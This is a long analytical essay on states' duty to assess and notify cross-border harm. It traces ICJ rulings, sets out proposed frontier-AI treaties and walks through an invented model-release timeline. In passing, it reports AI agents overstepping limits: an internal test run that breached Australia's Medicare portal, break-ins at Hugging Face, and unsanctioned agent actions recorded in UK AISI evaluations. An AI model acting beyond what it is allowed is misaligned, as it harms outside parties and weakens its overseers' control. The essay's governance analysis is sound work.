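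The judges disagreed about where the duty comes from. Judge Donoghue doubted that customary law contains a separate duty to assess. She would ask whether the state had been diligent, and a careless state could be responsible at the planning stage even if no harm followed. Judge Dugard thought the duty had to be separate. Otherwise, he warned, a state could build without an assessment and, if the river was unharmed, argue afterwards that there had never been a risk to assess. Still, both wanted courts to judge a government by what it should have done before work began.

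A third judge agreed in *Separate Opinion of Judge Bhandari* that Costa Rica should have assessed the impact of its road, but wrote that international law offered "almost no guidance" on when a state must carry out an assessment or what the assessment must cover. He proposed minimum standards, but the majority did not adopt any.

In 2022 the International Court of Justice ruled on notification in a dispute over the Silala, which rises from springs in Bolivia and flows into Chile. Chile complained that Bolivia had not notified it of works near the springs, and argued that a state must give notice of any measure that may have an adverse effect on shared water. The court held that customary law requires notification and consultation only when a planned activity poses a risk of significant harm to the other state. Chile had not shown that the works posed any such risk, so the court rejected its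 claim and Bolivia owed no remedy.

None of these cases resolves a circular problem. An affected state needs information to show that it is at risk, but its right to that information depends on there being a risk. The state of origin does the screening, and if it concludes that there is no danger, its neighbour may have to go to court to find out whether that was right.

### Paragraph 299 of the climate opinion

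In July 2025 the ICJ gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change, at the request of the UN General Assembly. Advisory opinions are not binding, but courts take them seriously. Bankes, in *What Are the Implications of the International Court's Climate Change Advisory Opinion*, quotes a Canadian federal judge who soon afterwards credited the ICJ's opinion with "substantial persuasive legal authority".

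The earlier cases all involved a project, a river and a neighbouring state, whereas greenhouse gases come from countless sources and affect everyone. The court held that the duty of prevention still applies, even where the harm comes from many activities that would be insignificant on their own. It described the standard of due diligence as stringent and listed what it involves, including legislation, enforcement and actively seeking scientific information. The list also includes impact assessment, which may need to be adapted to climate change, followed by notification and consultation.

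In paragraph 299, the court considered them "particularly warranted when an activity significantly affects collective efforts" against harm to the climate system. Its examples include changes of policy on exploiting resources linked to emissions. If a government reopened bidding for oil exploration, the decision might make a shared target harder for every other country to reach, even if it did not directly affect any particular neighbour. Foster, in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*, thinks the paragraph bears directly on official decisions about oil and gas. The paragraph is understandably attractive to people who want a similar duty for AI, where the affected state is often unknown in advance.

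Legal scholars disagree about how far the paragraph goes. In a Völkerrechtsblog post, Pathak reports two readings. Voigt treats the paragraph as a factor in judging individual fossil fuel projects that may affect other states' plans to give up such fuels. Van Asselt and Rao think it could go further and give countries vulnerable to climate change procedural rights in other nations' energy planning. Pathak goes further still and argues that consultation becomes a continuous part of making climate policy. Voigt's narrower reading would be much easier to apply. A court can tell whether a government gave notice before licensing an oil field, but it would struggle to say when a duty to consult continuously had begun or whether anyone had met it.

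A second dispute is whether the opinion ends the separation the court made in Pulp Mills. Brunnée, whom Pathak quotes, believes the court is "intent on overcoming" it, because states cannot prevent harm without the procedural steps. Pathak takes a middle position, arguing that a failure to consult can still be a breach by itself, but that when a state's fossil fuel policy is serious enough to be wrongful, the failure becomes part of that larger wrong.

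Mayer (2026), in *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, suggests that courts could treat the procedural steps as signs of whether a state is being diligent overall. A single missed notice would not be enough to presume that it isn't, but a repeated failure to take the steps would be, and the state could then try to rebut that presumption.

Mayer's reading fits the opinion better than the idea of a clean break, because the court relied on the "functional link" from paragraph 79 of the 2010 judgment. Foster likewise describes assessment and notification as elements of due diligence that also exist as independent requirements. But the court's approach to harm has changed since 2015, when the lack of proven harm was enough to clear Costa Rica of any substantive breach. In paragraph 409 of the opinion, the court said that a state commits a wrongful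 act if it fails to exercise due diligence in preventing significant harm. Bankes points out that this requires no proof of damage.

The change could matter most for remedies. One of the two reasons for letting Botnia's mill stand was that Uruguay had breached only procedural duties. If a skipped procedural step can now help to prove a breach of the duty of prevention itself, the next government in Uruguay's position will find that argument harder to make. It could still rely on the other reason, that it was free to build once talks had failed. A neighbour seeking compensation would still have to prove a loss. According to Pathak, the court let states that have suffered no injury of their own demand that a breach stop and not recur, but did not address whether they could claim reparation on behalf of the victims. No court has yet applied paragraph 299 to a state that failed to notify.

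### What a breach has cost

Court rulings are good evidence of what the law requires but not of how often states obey it, because few disputes reach a judge. The ICJ could hear Argentina's case only because the 1975 treaty allowed either side to bring one. Many states have no such agreement with the neighbour they would want to sue.

Within those limits, the duty to assess serious cross-border risks is well established. The court has upheld it repeatedly since 2010, though its judges disagree about the legal basis. However, the state that wants the project decides most of what the assessment must cover. Uruguay lost for failing to inform, notify and negotiate, and Costa Rica for failing to assess its road, but neither paid anything for the breach and both kept what they had built. A government that weighed only the likely judgment against a year's delay would have had little reason to comply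 before building. If assessment duties do change what governments build, that is more likely because officials learn from the study, or come under pressure from people who read it, than because they fear the court.

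## Whether the existing duty covers AI

The disputes that courts have ruled on so far concerned rivers, roads and greenhouse gases. Whether the same duty binds a country that hosts a frontier AI developer is a question lawyers have had to argue from general principles. The case that it does has four premises:

1. Customary law requires states to take care that activities under their control do not significantly harm other states.
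2. That duty extends beyond harm to the environment.
3. Frontier AI carries a risk of significant harm in other states.
4. Taking care includes assessing such a risk before the activity begins.

If all four are true, the United States must already make sure that somebody assesses what an OpenAI model might do in Australia before the company runs or releases it. An argument like this can show that a duty follows from rules states have accepted, but it is much weaker if the states concerned deny having accepted them.

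Hardly anyone disputes that states have a duty to take care. Even Kenny (2023), the main critic of extending the duty to computer networks, agrees in *Cyber Operations and the Status of Due Diligence Obligations in International Law* that customary law requires states to take appropriate measures against cross-border pollution and to notify and consult their neighbours. The dispute is over whether the duty covers only pollution or cross-border harm in general.

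### Pollution, or harm in general

In *Handle with Care*, Coco and Dias (2024) apply the duty to civilian and military AI, basing their argument partly on the duty's history. The duty grew out of disputes over weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda, long before governments worried about the environment. In 1983 the International Law Commission's rapporteur, Robert Quentin-Baxter, said there was no intention of limiting the subject to ecology, and the commission's final articles cover harm to people and property as well as the environment.

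They also rely on the Corfu Channel case of 1949. British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The ICJ held that Albania should have warned the ships, partly because no state may knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate the rights of others. Kenny replies that the ruling depended on ships' specific right to pass through coastal waters. When the ICJ later affirmed the duty of prevention, it described the duty as part of environmental law. In a 2007 case about genocide, it declined to set a general rule for every duty to prevent something. If the duty of prevention covered all activities, Kenny argues, states would already owe each other diligence in supervising their banks, yet in fact they have accepted only non-binding standards for this.

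The 1949 judgment supports Coco and Dias more than Kenny allows, since the judges listed the obligation separately from the freedom of shipping. Banking is a harder example for them, because a banking collapse can do enormous damage abroad. However, Kreuzer (2024), in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, cites scholars who think the duty does apply to banking, tax and currency law.

### The "physical consequences" limit

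The strongest obstacle to applying the existing duty to AI is that the 2001 articles on preventing harm cover only "physical consequences", while much of the harm AI can do crosses borders as data.

A smelter causes harm by a physical route, because its smoke crosses the border and kills trees. In the Medicare breach, only data moved, and there was no physical damage. Other cases fall in between. An AI-run attack that cut the power to a hospital would cross the border as data and cause physical injury. If someone used a model's advice to make a pathogen, the injuries would be physical, but a person in a laboratory, perhaps in a third country, would have acted between the model's answer and the first infection. The state of origin could argue that the harm came from information, or from that person, and not from any physical use of its territory. A data centre uses land and electricity, but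 the model's danger does not come from that use.

The commission did not adopt the limit to physical harm as a finding about customary law, so the articles leave open whether customary law covers harm through data. Kreuzer recounts that the commission first discussed a wider scope and then excluded non-physical harm to keep the project manageable. During the drafting, the Netherlands doubted that "physical" was broad enough. One of the commission's own surveys pointed to rules on broadcasting, where a 1927 treaty already required states to run their radio stations, as far as possible, without disturbing other countries' signals. But anyone who claims that customary law covers harm through data cannot cite the articles as authority, and needs evidence that states agree.

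In its official position on international law in cyberspace, Costa Rica says the duty covers non-physical harm to people, property or the environment, including harm caused through information and communications technology. Its examples are online incitement to violence and disinformation campaigns that harm individuals, whether or not they infringe another state's rights. It cites a 1936 treaty on broadcasting in support, but that treaty binds only its parties, and Kenny lists harmful broadcasts among the fields where states have accepted only non-binding standards.

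A government's statement of what it believes the law requires counts towards customary law, but Costa Rica is far more likely to be an affected state than a state of origin. Kreuzer reports that the Netherlands also counts non-physical harm, and that Germany has taken a similar view on the related question of when a cyber operation violates sovereignty. Kreuzer finds it unconvincing to exclude such harm, partly because the duty would then have little practical use online, but concedes that more statements from governments would be desirable. A rule's usefulness gives states a reason to accept it but does not show that they have done so.

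### The dispute over cyber due diligence

*Cyber Due Diligence* (Coco and de Souza Dias, 2021) makes the fullest argument for a duty that covers data. It argues that international law applies to new technology by default, unless states agree on an exception. On this view, states need no special cyber rule because they are already bound by a "patchwork" of older duties, including the duty of prevention, the Corfu Channel rule and human rights law.

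Kenny objects that due diligence is a standard for judging how well a state has performed some other duty, and cannot create duties by itself. Coco and de Souza Dias also treat it as a standard, but they disagree with Kenny about who bears the burden of proof. They think the general duty applies to a new field until states exclude it, whereas Kenny thinks it does not apply until states extend it.

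Kenny has the better evidence on what states have accepted so far. In 2021 a UN group of experts from 25 governments, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, agreed on a "voluntary, non-binding norm" that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts online. A parallel UN group open to every state could not agree even on non-binding wording. The United States, Britain and Israel say they do not see enough state practice to establish a binding rule. Argentina denies that any such obligation exists, and New Zealand is "not yet convinced". Kenny acknowledges that a growing number of states, mostly European, support a binding duty, but they disagree about what it requires.

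The American position matters most for AI. To establish a customary rule, the ICJ looks for extensive and nearly uniform state practice that includes the states whose interests are specially affected. A rule on frontier AI would affect the United States most, because several leading developers are based there.

However, the positions Kenny quotes are about hacking and date from 2023 or earlier. Governments feared having to monitor all the traffic that crosses their networks, and New Zealand insisted that states have no such obligation. Frontier AI developers are few and known to their governments, so a state could consistently reject a duty to monitor all network traffic and still accept a duty to supervise those companies.

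### How serious the risk has to be

Kreuzer argues that the duty covers even general risks, where nobody yet knows exactly how the harm would come about. Due diligence often means passing laws, and governments usually pass laws against general dangers. Purely hypothetical scenarios do not count, and a remote risk calls for less effort. Coco and Dias add that a government cannot use the unpredictability of AI as an excuse, because it is well known that these systems can fail in situations they were not trained for.

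The Medicare breach would probably not count as significant harm by itself, because it had no measurable effect on anyone's health or property. It is more likely to meet another test that Kreuzer discusses, which is whether the harm has become a concern between governments. But that test is little help to an official deciding in advance whether to order an assessment, since the result depends on who complains afterwards. Kreuzer's argument about cumulative harm is more helpful. The Trail Smelter tribunal added up damage to trees over several years, and a long series of small intrusions by one developer's agents could add up to significant harm in the same way.

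Disastrous harm fits the 2001 definition of risk more easily, because even a low probability of it is enough. But nobody can say which state would suffer. The ICJ's 2025 climate opinion helps by analogy, since the court applied the duty of prevention to emissions that harm every country. The opinion does not extend the duty to harm through data, because climate change is physical and environmental. The court was also able to rely on broad scientific agreement and on "collective efforts" that states had already promised to make. Governments have set no shared limit for AI comparable to the temperature goal of the Paris Agreement, so it is harder to say what a new model would undermine.

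### Whether taking care means assessing first

Someone can accept that the duty covers harm through data and still deny that it requires an assessment. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 handbook on cyber operations from a NATO-affiliated centre, takes roughly this position. It says that due diligence binds states in cyberspace, but only once a harmful operation is under way or imminent. On this view, the United States would have to stop an agent that it knew to be attacking Medicare, but need not have studied the agent beforehand. Coco and de Souza Dias consider this too narrow, and point out that China, Japan and Britain already provide for monitoring of cyber threats. A duty to notify has even less support. Kreuzer finds that states have been reluctant to commit to one and that it is only beginning to emerge.

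Coco and Dias want states to ensure that AI systems undergo continuous impact assessments, from the first design to deployment. Assessors would examine the training data, the system's accuracy, its behaviour in unforeseen circumstances and whether anyone can explain its decisions. They say that if nobody can, states should avoid machine learning and perhaps go back to simpler programs. Read strictly, this could rule out today's frontier models, because developers can explain these models' answers only in part. The duty would then be substantive as well as procedural. Coco and Dias offer these measures as a guide to diligent conduct, and they go well beyond anything the ICJ has required.

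Coco and de Souza Dias also weaken the case for assessment by holding that a state breaches the duty of prevention only if harm occurs and the state then fails to compensate the victim. On that view, a government could skip every assessment without breaching the duty, as long as no harm occurred. That is hard to reconcile with the ICJ's ruling on Costa Rica's road, where the court found Costa Rica in breach for failing to do an assessment, even though nobody had proved significant harm.

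A duty of prior review already exists for weapons. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether using a new weapon would be lawful, and the parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons have accepted that this applies to lethal autonomous weapons. But each state decides how to run the review, which must assess only whether the weapon is lawful, not how it could harm other countries.

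### From precaution to a duty to regulate

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) avoids most of the dispute over cyberspace. It deals with human extinction and starts from the precautionary principle. Governments endorsed that principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

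They first note that this principle has spread from the environment to public health, food safety and biotechnology, and infer that it is now a general principle of international law. They argue that it applies to AI because the damage would be irreversible and researchers disagree about whether the threat is real. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Next, they argue that the principle obliges states to act. In 2011, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a state which ignores "plausible indications" of risk is not being diligent. Finally, they invoke the right to life, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. Human rights law has a practical advantage because many bodies can already hear complaints under it.

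Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must regulate AI, which is a stronger duty than assessing it. In one passage they go further and argue that no developer should be allowed to put a product on the market until its potential adverse effects are fully understood, which would amount to a licensing requirement with a very demanding test. They concede that reversing the burden of proof in this way lacks sufficient international support, and the ICJ refused to do it in Pulp Mills.

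Several of the rulings they cite fit a duty to assess and inform better than a duty to regulate. In *Tătar v. Romania*, the European Court of Human Rights faulted Romania for failing to seriously assess certain industrial risks and inform the public. In the MOX Plant case, the law of the sea tribunal told Ireland and Britain to exchange information about the risks of a nuclear plant and cooperate in dealing with them. The 2011 opinion goes further by requiring "all appropriate measures" to prevent damage, but it concerned seabed mining.

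A government could resist the argument by disputing the legal status of the precautionary principle. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general or customary rule, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst thinks that under general international law it applies only to the environment. A government could also accept the principle but deny that it requires states to do anything. The international lawyer James Crawford described a weaker reading in which precaution only justifies regulation. The trade rulings on asbestos and hormone-treated beef fit that reading, because they concern what a state may restrict rather than what it must restrict.

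The legal scholar John McGinnis objects that the benefits of AI are certain and the risk of extinction is not, so regulation aimed at that risk should wait. Druzin and colleagues reply that McGinnis relies on Cass Sunstein's criticism of precaution, but Sunstein accepts precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Their reply is good for measures that cost little, as an assessment does compared with training a frontier model. It is less convincing for keeping a useful model off the market until its effects are fully understood, because that could mean losing large benefits.

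The right to life also does not fully support a cross-border duty, because states owe it to people within their jurisdiction. Costa Rica interprets jurisdiction to include anyone, however far away, whose enjoyment of rights is under a state's effective control. Coco and Dias say only that human rights duties "arguably" extend abroad in this way. How far jurisdiction extends hardly matters for extinction, since a government that protected its own population would protect everyone else's too. It does matter for an attack on an Australian hospital, because the United States could owe its own residents a well-regulated AI industry without owing Australia a copy of the assessment or a hearing.

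## Proposals for an AI assessment duty and how one would run

It is doubtful that customary law already obliges governments to assess what frontier AI could do abroad, so several groups have proposed new obligations in a treaty or national statute. Readers can use these proposals to judge whether the parts of a duty would fit together and where they might fail, but not whether governments would sign or developers would comply. None of the proposals below adopts the whole Espoo sequence from screening to monitoring, so anyone who wants that sequence for frontier AI has to combine parts of different proposals, some of which are for much stricter measures.

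### Framework conventions

A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and leaves most of the detail to later agreements, often called protocols. For example, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement added detail to the 1992 UN climate convention.

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) recommends a hybrid convention for AI that would be specific where governments already agree and vague where they disagree. An international body would check compliance from the start. The convention would also list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, because protocols are often slow. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force eleven years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after it. Long delays are not inevitable, since the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer entered into force only four months after its parent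 convention.

The specific part would include bans, such as one on developing or deploying highly advanced systems that could plan over long periods. Companies now sell agents that work through long tasks, so that 2024 wording, taken literally, might outlaw products already in use. A duty to assess goes out of date more slowly because it requires an assessment of what a particular model might do.

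Villalobos and Maas would encourage states to join by making access to other countries' markets depend on meeting international standards of due diligence or risk management. They also mention a possible protocol on AI safety and model evaluation. A duty to assess a model and notify other states would fit in that protocol, though they do not design one.

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, outline a safety protocol. States would promise not to allow any AI system under their effective control to pose an unacceptable risk to global public safety. They would also enforce common standards and cooperate with monitoring of their AI facilities. What a developer may do would depend on how risky its system is:

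- if the risk is negligible, there are no common restrictions;
- if it is manageable, everyone who develops or uses the system needs a licence that meets global standards;
- if it is tolerable, only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system;
- if it is unacceptable, nobody may develop the system until better safety measures exist.

Someone would have to assess each system to place it on this scale, but the result would limit what the developer may do. Under the two strictest levels, the state of origin would also lose the final decision. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest borrowing risk limits from other industries, such as the usual requirement that a nuclear plant have less than a one in 10,000 chance per year of severe core damage. Engineers can estimate that figure for a reactor, but no accepted method produces a comparable one for an AI model.

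*International law and advanced AI* (Baker, 2024), a survey of possible binding rules, comes closest to proposing a procedural duty. States could be required to notify each other, or a treaty body, before anyone in their territory begins training an advanced system, so that governments can meet and discuss precautions. They could also be required to send a warning when a model crosses a capability threshold or a security incident occurs. Alternatively, Baker suggests, the training could require approval from other states or the treaty body, which would give foreign governments the veto that the Lac Lanoux tribunal denied Spain. Baker describes the notification option in a single sentence and does not say what a notice should contain or how long other states would have to reply.

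### Certification and conditional treaties

Other proposals set substantive limits directly. In 2023 Robert Trager and others proposed that an international organisation certify countries whose governments supervise AI developers to an agreed standard. Other states would refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals of this kind and proposes a conditional treaty. The treaty would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, measured in arithmetic operations. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's security and its management. A network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. The proposals the paper reviews set their lowest thresholds for regulation between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold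 range.

Certification and conditional treaties both need a pass mark, which evaluations are poorly suited to provide. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wrote in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also report researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but is not necessarily dangerous if it passes. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

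An impact assessment can use such results without a pass mark, because it can report them with their uncertainties and let other governments draw their own conclusions. The drawback is that no one is required to act if those governments are alarmed.

### The Council of Europe's convention

One binding treaty on AI already exists, but it is not yet in force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 at a meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at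 least three of them from Council of Europe members.

The lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the treaty "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). He means that it is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments that have signed it must already avoid defeating its purpose, but this is a much weaker duty than having to carry out an assessment.

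The assessment duty in article 16 requires each party to adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to keep doing so throughout a system's life. The Council of Europe has also published HUDERIA, a non-binding method for doing this. It has four parts: an analysis of the system's context, engagement with the people it may affect, an assessment of how severe and likely the effects are, and a plan to reduce them. A developer assessing a model's hacking abilities could use the engagement step to ask hospital administrators how an attack would affect their hospitals. Neither text sets up a procedure for one government to notify another before a release.

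*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that article 16 addresses AI systems in general, not the capabilities of general-purpose models. A government could comply by assessing software that ranks welfare claims, without testing whether a frontier model can break into a power grid.

The treaty also gives each party some choice in how it deals with companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's own obligations to them, the EU will rely on its AI Act, and Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit the treaty's effect. Villalobos and Maas add that the treaty makes exceptions for national security, defence and work done before deployment. The pre-deployment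 exception could leave out internal test runs like the one that reached Australia's Medicare portal.

### A British law that reaches foreign developers

An affected state can pass its own law instead of waiting for the state of origin to act. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) reports the conclusions of an expert meeting in Oxford on how Britain could do this. The law would apply to foreign companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. British regulators would normally rely on credible assurances from the developer's home regulator, but could still act directly in an emergency.

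A developer in California would then need only one assessment, done in its home country, which British officials could read and question. The plan works only if the home country has a regulator whose assurances deserve trust. It also depends on the developer wanting to do business in Britain, so a country with a small market would gain less from copying it.

Caputo and colleagues propose offering free evaluations and safety certification to developers of open-weight models, who are harder to regulate because others adapt and run the models they publish. A small developer might welcome a test it could not otherwise afford, but a developer that expects a bad result has less reason to accept.

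The British government was still preparing its bill when the experts met. As of July 2026, according to Schwab and colleagues, no British statute placed a duty on providers of general-purpose models.

### What twenty jurisdictions have chosen

The mapping by Schwab and colleagues shows which parts of an assessment duty lawmakers have already tried. It covers 19 countries and the EU, with data up to 30 July 2026, and leaves out the United States and China. By design, none of the twenty hosts a frontier developer, so nearly all of them would be affected states under a cross-border duty. The mapping includes 382 relevant provisions from 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, but only 22 per cent are in binding law.

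Most jurisdictions define the models they cover with a written description, such as software that generates text or images. Only the EU and South Korea also use the amount of computation used to train the model. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but lets the developer argue otherwise. Korea sets the threshold at 10²⁶ and also requires that the model be state of the art and its potential harm severe. A model between the two thresholds therefore falls under the stricter rules in the EU but not in Korea.

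As for who does the assessing, 46 per cent of the provisions on risk assessment give the job to a public authority. That sounds like independent scrutiny, but much of it consists of risk registers and general monitoring, and none of it is aimed specifically at the period before release. Rules on testing usually let the organisation check its own work. Ninety of 136 testing provisions mention self-assessment, and thirty allow for an independent third party. In binding law, only the EU's AI Act and Korea's 2025 framework act require the company that built a model to evaluate it. (The study's abstract credits the EU alone, but its detailed count includes Korea.)

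Fewer than a third of the risk assessment provisions apply to a model before its release. Bills in Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria would require developers to carry out assessments, but none has passed.

The weakest point for a cross-border duty is disclosure. Fewer than a quarter of the risk assessment provisions require the assessor to share the assessment with a named authority, and 65 per cent expressly do not. In those cases the developer's own government may never receive the assessment, and so could not pass it on to neighbouring countries.

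Lawmakers have also required tests without saying what counts as passing. An international standard could help. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from New York University's research centre CIC, lists a global framework for evaluating frontier AI as one of six results that governments should negotiate.

The mapping records what the texts require, but practice can be stricter. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there take ministry guidance to mean "obey", although Japan has no binding law of this kind. Even so, a treaty that only required each state to apply its existing rules would give other countries little to read.

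### An invented release

Suppose a group of states has agreed on a treaty that combines these parts with the environmental procedure. A developer in state A wants to publish the weights of a new model on 1 September 2027. The model takes 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train and turns out to be very good at breaking into computer systems.

Where publishing weights needs no permit, the Espoo procedure would not apply, and the International Law Commission's scheme would require a licence. The invented treaty is milder than a licence requirement. State A's law forbids publication until the developer has filed an assessment and other states have had time to respond, but the developer then decides for itself whether to publish.

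| Date in 2027 | Step | Who receives what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Early notice, before training | State A's AI authority receives the training plan; all treaty members receive a short version through an online clearing house |
| 7 June | Screening | The authority receives the first test results; all members receive its decision that a full assessment is necessary, with reasons |
| 5 July | Assessment and notice | The authority receives the full assessment; members and the public receive a summary; each member's contact point receives a confidential annex |
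| 5 July to 16 August | Consultation | The authority and the developer receive questions, facts and proposals from other states |
| 30 August | Decision | All members receive the developer's decision, its reasons and the authority's comments |
| After release | Monitoring | The clearing house receives incident reports; all members receive regular summaries and urgent warnings |

### Early notice and screening

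The February notice exists because training and internal use may matter more than release, as the break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare suggest. Government testing carries the same risk. Schwab and colleagues report that UK AISI recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action in ten evaluation runs.

Nobody knows before training what the model will be able to do, so the notice can give only the planned compute, the timetable, the safeguards during internal tests, whether agents will have internet access, and a 24-hour telephone number. It covers the whole development programme, not each training run. This is roughly Baker's notification option with some contents added.

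By June the developer has a model it can test. The testers first remove its safeguards, because anyone who downloads the weights could do the same. The model breaks into copies of hospital networks through an outdated remote-access program.

A state that decides for itself when the duty applies can avoid it. If state A had copied Korea's compute threshold of 10²⁶, this model would have fallen outside the rules and nobody would have tested it. The treaty therefore has to set the threshold. In the invented case, compute determines which models need screening, and test results determine which of those need a full assessment. Outsiders can estimate compute, so a developer would find it hard to hide a very large model. The compute threshold would need frequent revision as training becomes more efficient. Scholefield and colleagues cite one proposal to review such thresholds every couple of months.

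The authority could still declare alarming test results harmless. The invented treaty would then require it to publish its reasons, as the BBNJ Agreement does, and would let any member ask a panel of experts for a second opinion. An Espoo inquiry can take ten months, which would be too slow, so the treaty would have to appoint the panel in advance, give it perhaps three weeks and keep the ban on publication in place until it reports. State A could still send the panel misleading data, but that would be riskier than keeping quiet.

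No screening rule binds a country that stays out of the treaty. The market-access conditions in Villalobos and Maas's convention are meant to address that problem, and a law like the one Caputo and colleagues describe would give an affected state another way to reach the developer.

### Assessment and secrecy

The developer writes the assessment because it knows the model best. State A must check the assessment and take responsibility for it, in line with the Pulp Mills ruling. The assessment describes the tests, their methods and results, and what remains unknown.

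The assessment should also cover what the model adds to tools that attackers already have. Publishing the weights may change little if equally capable ones are already online, but if nothing comparable is available, the release could give thousands of people an ability that only skilled hackers had before. Researchers can measure the difference by giving some people the model and others ordinary tools, then comparing how far each group gets. Such tests appear only twice in the rules that Schwab and colleagues mapped, so the treaty would have to require them explicitly.

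Some of this information has to stay secret. The developer will want to protect its training methods, and criminals could use a full account of the successful attacks to repeat them.

Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, which proposes a different kind of notice. Governments would notify a committee of their own legislature within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. The notice would describe the intended targets and foreseeable side effects but leave out the classified evidence. In closed session, committee members could then question the officials who reviewed the weapon. Malik and colleagues reason that a misleading summary is easy to write, but several people would find it hard to keep a false story consistent under questioning. They know of no direct test of this idea.

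In the hypothetical case, the public summary says that the model can break into hospital networks. The confidential annex names the type of remote-access program at fault but leaves out the method of attack. Experts from other states can question the testers by video.

This works less well between rivals. A hostile government could pass the annex to its own hackers, who would learn where to look. State A might reasonably withhold the annex under a security exception like the one in the 2001 articles and give that government only a general description of the danger. Rivals would therefore learn less from the procedure than countries that trust each other.

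### Consultation with every state at once

For an open-weight model, the clearing house has to notify every member, and many will not read the notice closely. The treaty could therefore reserve detailed consultation for states that submit facts about their own exposure.

State B reports that 140 of its hospitals use the outdated program and that the manufacturer cannot replace it everywhere before 25 October. The developer could not have learned this from its own tests. State C has no experts who can judge the assessment, so it relies on an analysis that several neighbours wrote together, much as Caputo and colleagues recommend that Britain rely on foreign regulators. Using the neighbours' analysis saves work, but state C may have weaknesses that they do not share. State D asks the developer never to publish the weights at all.

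A six-month wait, the maximum under the 2001 articles, would last until January 2028. By then the developer might have a newer model, and a competitor outside the treaty might have published something similar. The invented treaty allows six weeks, so the decision would come 12 weeks after screening. Part of that time overlaps with safety testing that a careful developer would do anyway.

Six weeks is short for a health ministry that has to find out what software its hospitals run. The February notice helps a little, because officials then know roughly when to expect the assessment. For later versions of the same model, the developer could file only what has changed, so everyone would have less to read. The treaty could also allow one short extension for a state that has found a specific weakness and needs time to fix it. Developers would object that any government can find a weakness if it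 looks for one, so the treaty would have to cap the total extension across all states at a fixed number of weeks.

### A decision that nobody can reverse

Because nobody can recall published weights, any change an affected state wants has to come before publication. The assessment therefore needs to cover the options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. For example, the developer could sell access first and publish the weights later. It could also give security teams an early copy so they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool.

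In the hypothetical case, the developer offers the model as a service from 1 September and postpones releasing the weights until 25 October, when state B expects its hospitals to be ready. The developer rejects state D's request and explains why it thinks the benefits of open publication outweigh the remaining risk. State A's authority adds that it finds the explanation thin.

The developer could instead have published the weights on 1 September with a page of reasons, and state B could not have stopped it. The duty would still have been useful, because it would have given state B eight weeks' warning, enough time to disconnect the most exposed hospitals from the internet or put extra staff on watch.

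Some governments will think a warning is not enough when the release is permanent and the model can attack hospitals. They could give state A's authority the power to refuse the release, which would turn the duty into a licence of the kind Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose for manageable risks. The authority would then need to decide how much danger is unacceptable, which tests cannot yet settle.

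### Monitoring copies that nobody controls

From 25 October the developer no longer knows who is running the model or what for. It can count downloads from its own site, but it cannot see attacks. The useful information comes from hospitals, security companies and national cyber agencies in other countries, which may know that an attack happened but not which model the attacker used.

Existing reporting rules would not bring this information together. Schwab and colleagues found that under every reporting duty in their sample, a single organisation reports on what it controls. No body in the sample has the job of combining reports about several models or from several providers. The clearing house could do this by collecting incident reports from all treaty members and looking for patterns, such as a sudden rise in attacks on one type of software.

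If it finds such a rise in December, well above what the assessment predicted, state A must warn all members at once, and state B can check whether any hospital still uses the old program. The developer must then explain in its next assessment why the last prediction was wrong, and other governments will know better what to ask.

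## Whether environmental assessments have changed decisions

The developer in the invented case delayed its release to give state B's hospitals time, but it was free to refuse. Governments have run environmental assessments on similar terms since the 1970s, and researchers have tried to find out whether the projects changed as a result. Most asked the people involved, and a few compared projects statistically. Their studies give a fair idea of which changes are common, but much weaker evidence of how many the assessments caused, because researchers can rarely find similar projects that went ahead without one.

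### How a duty to look could work

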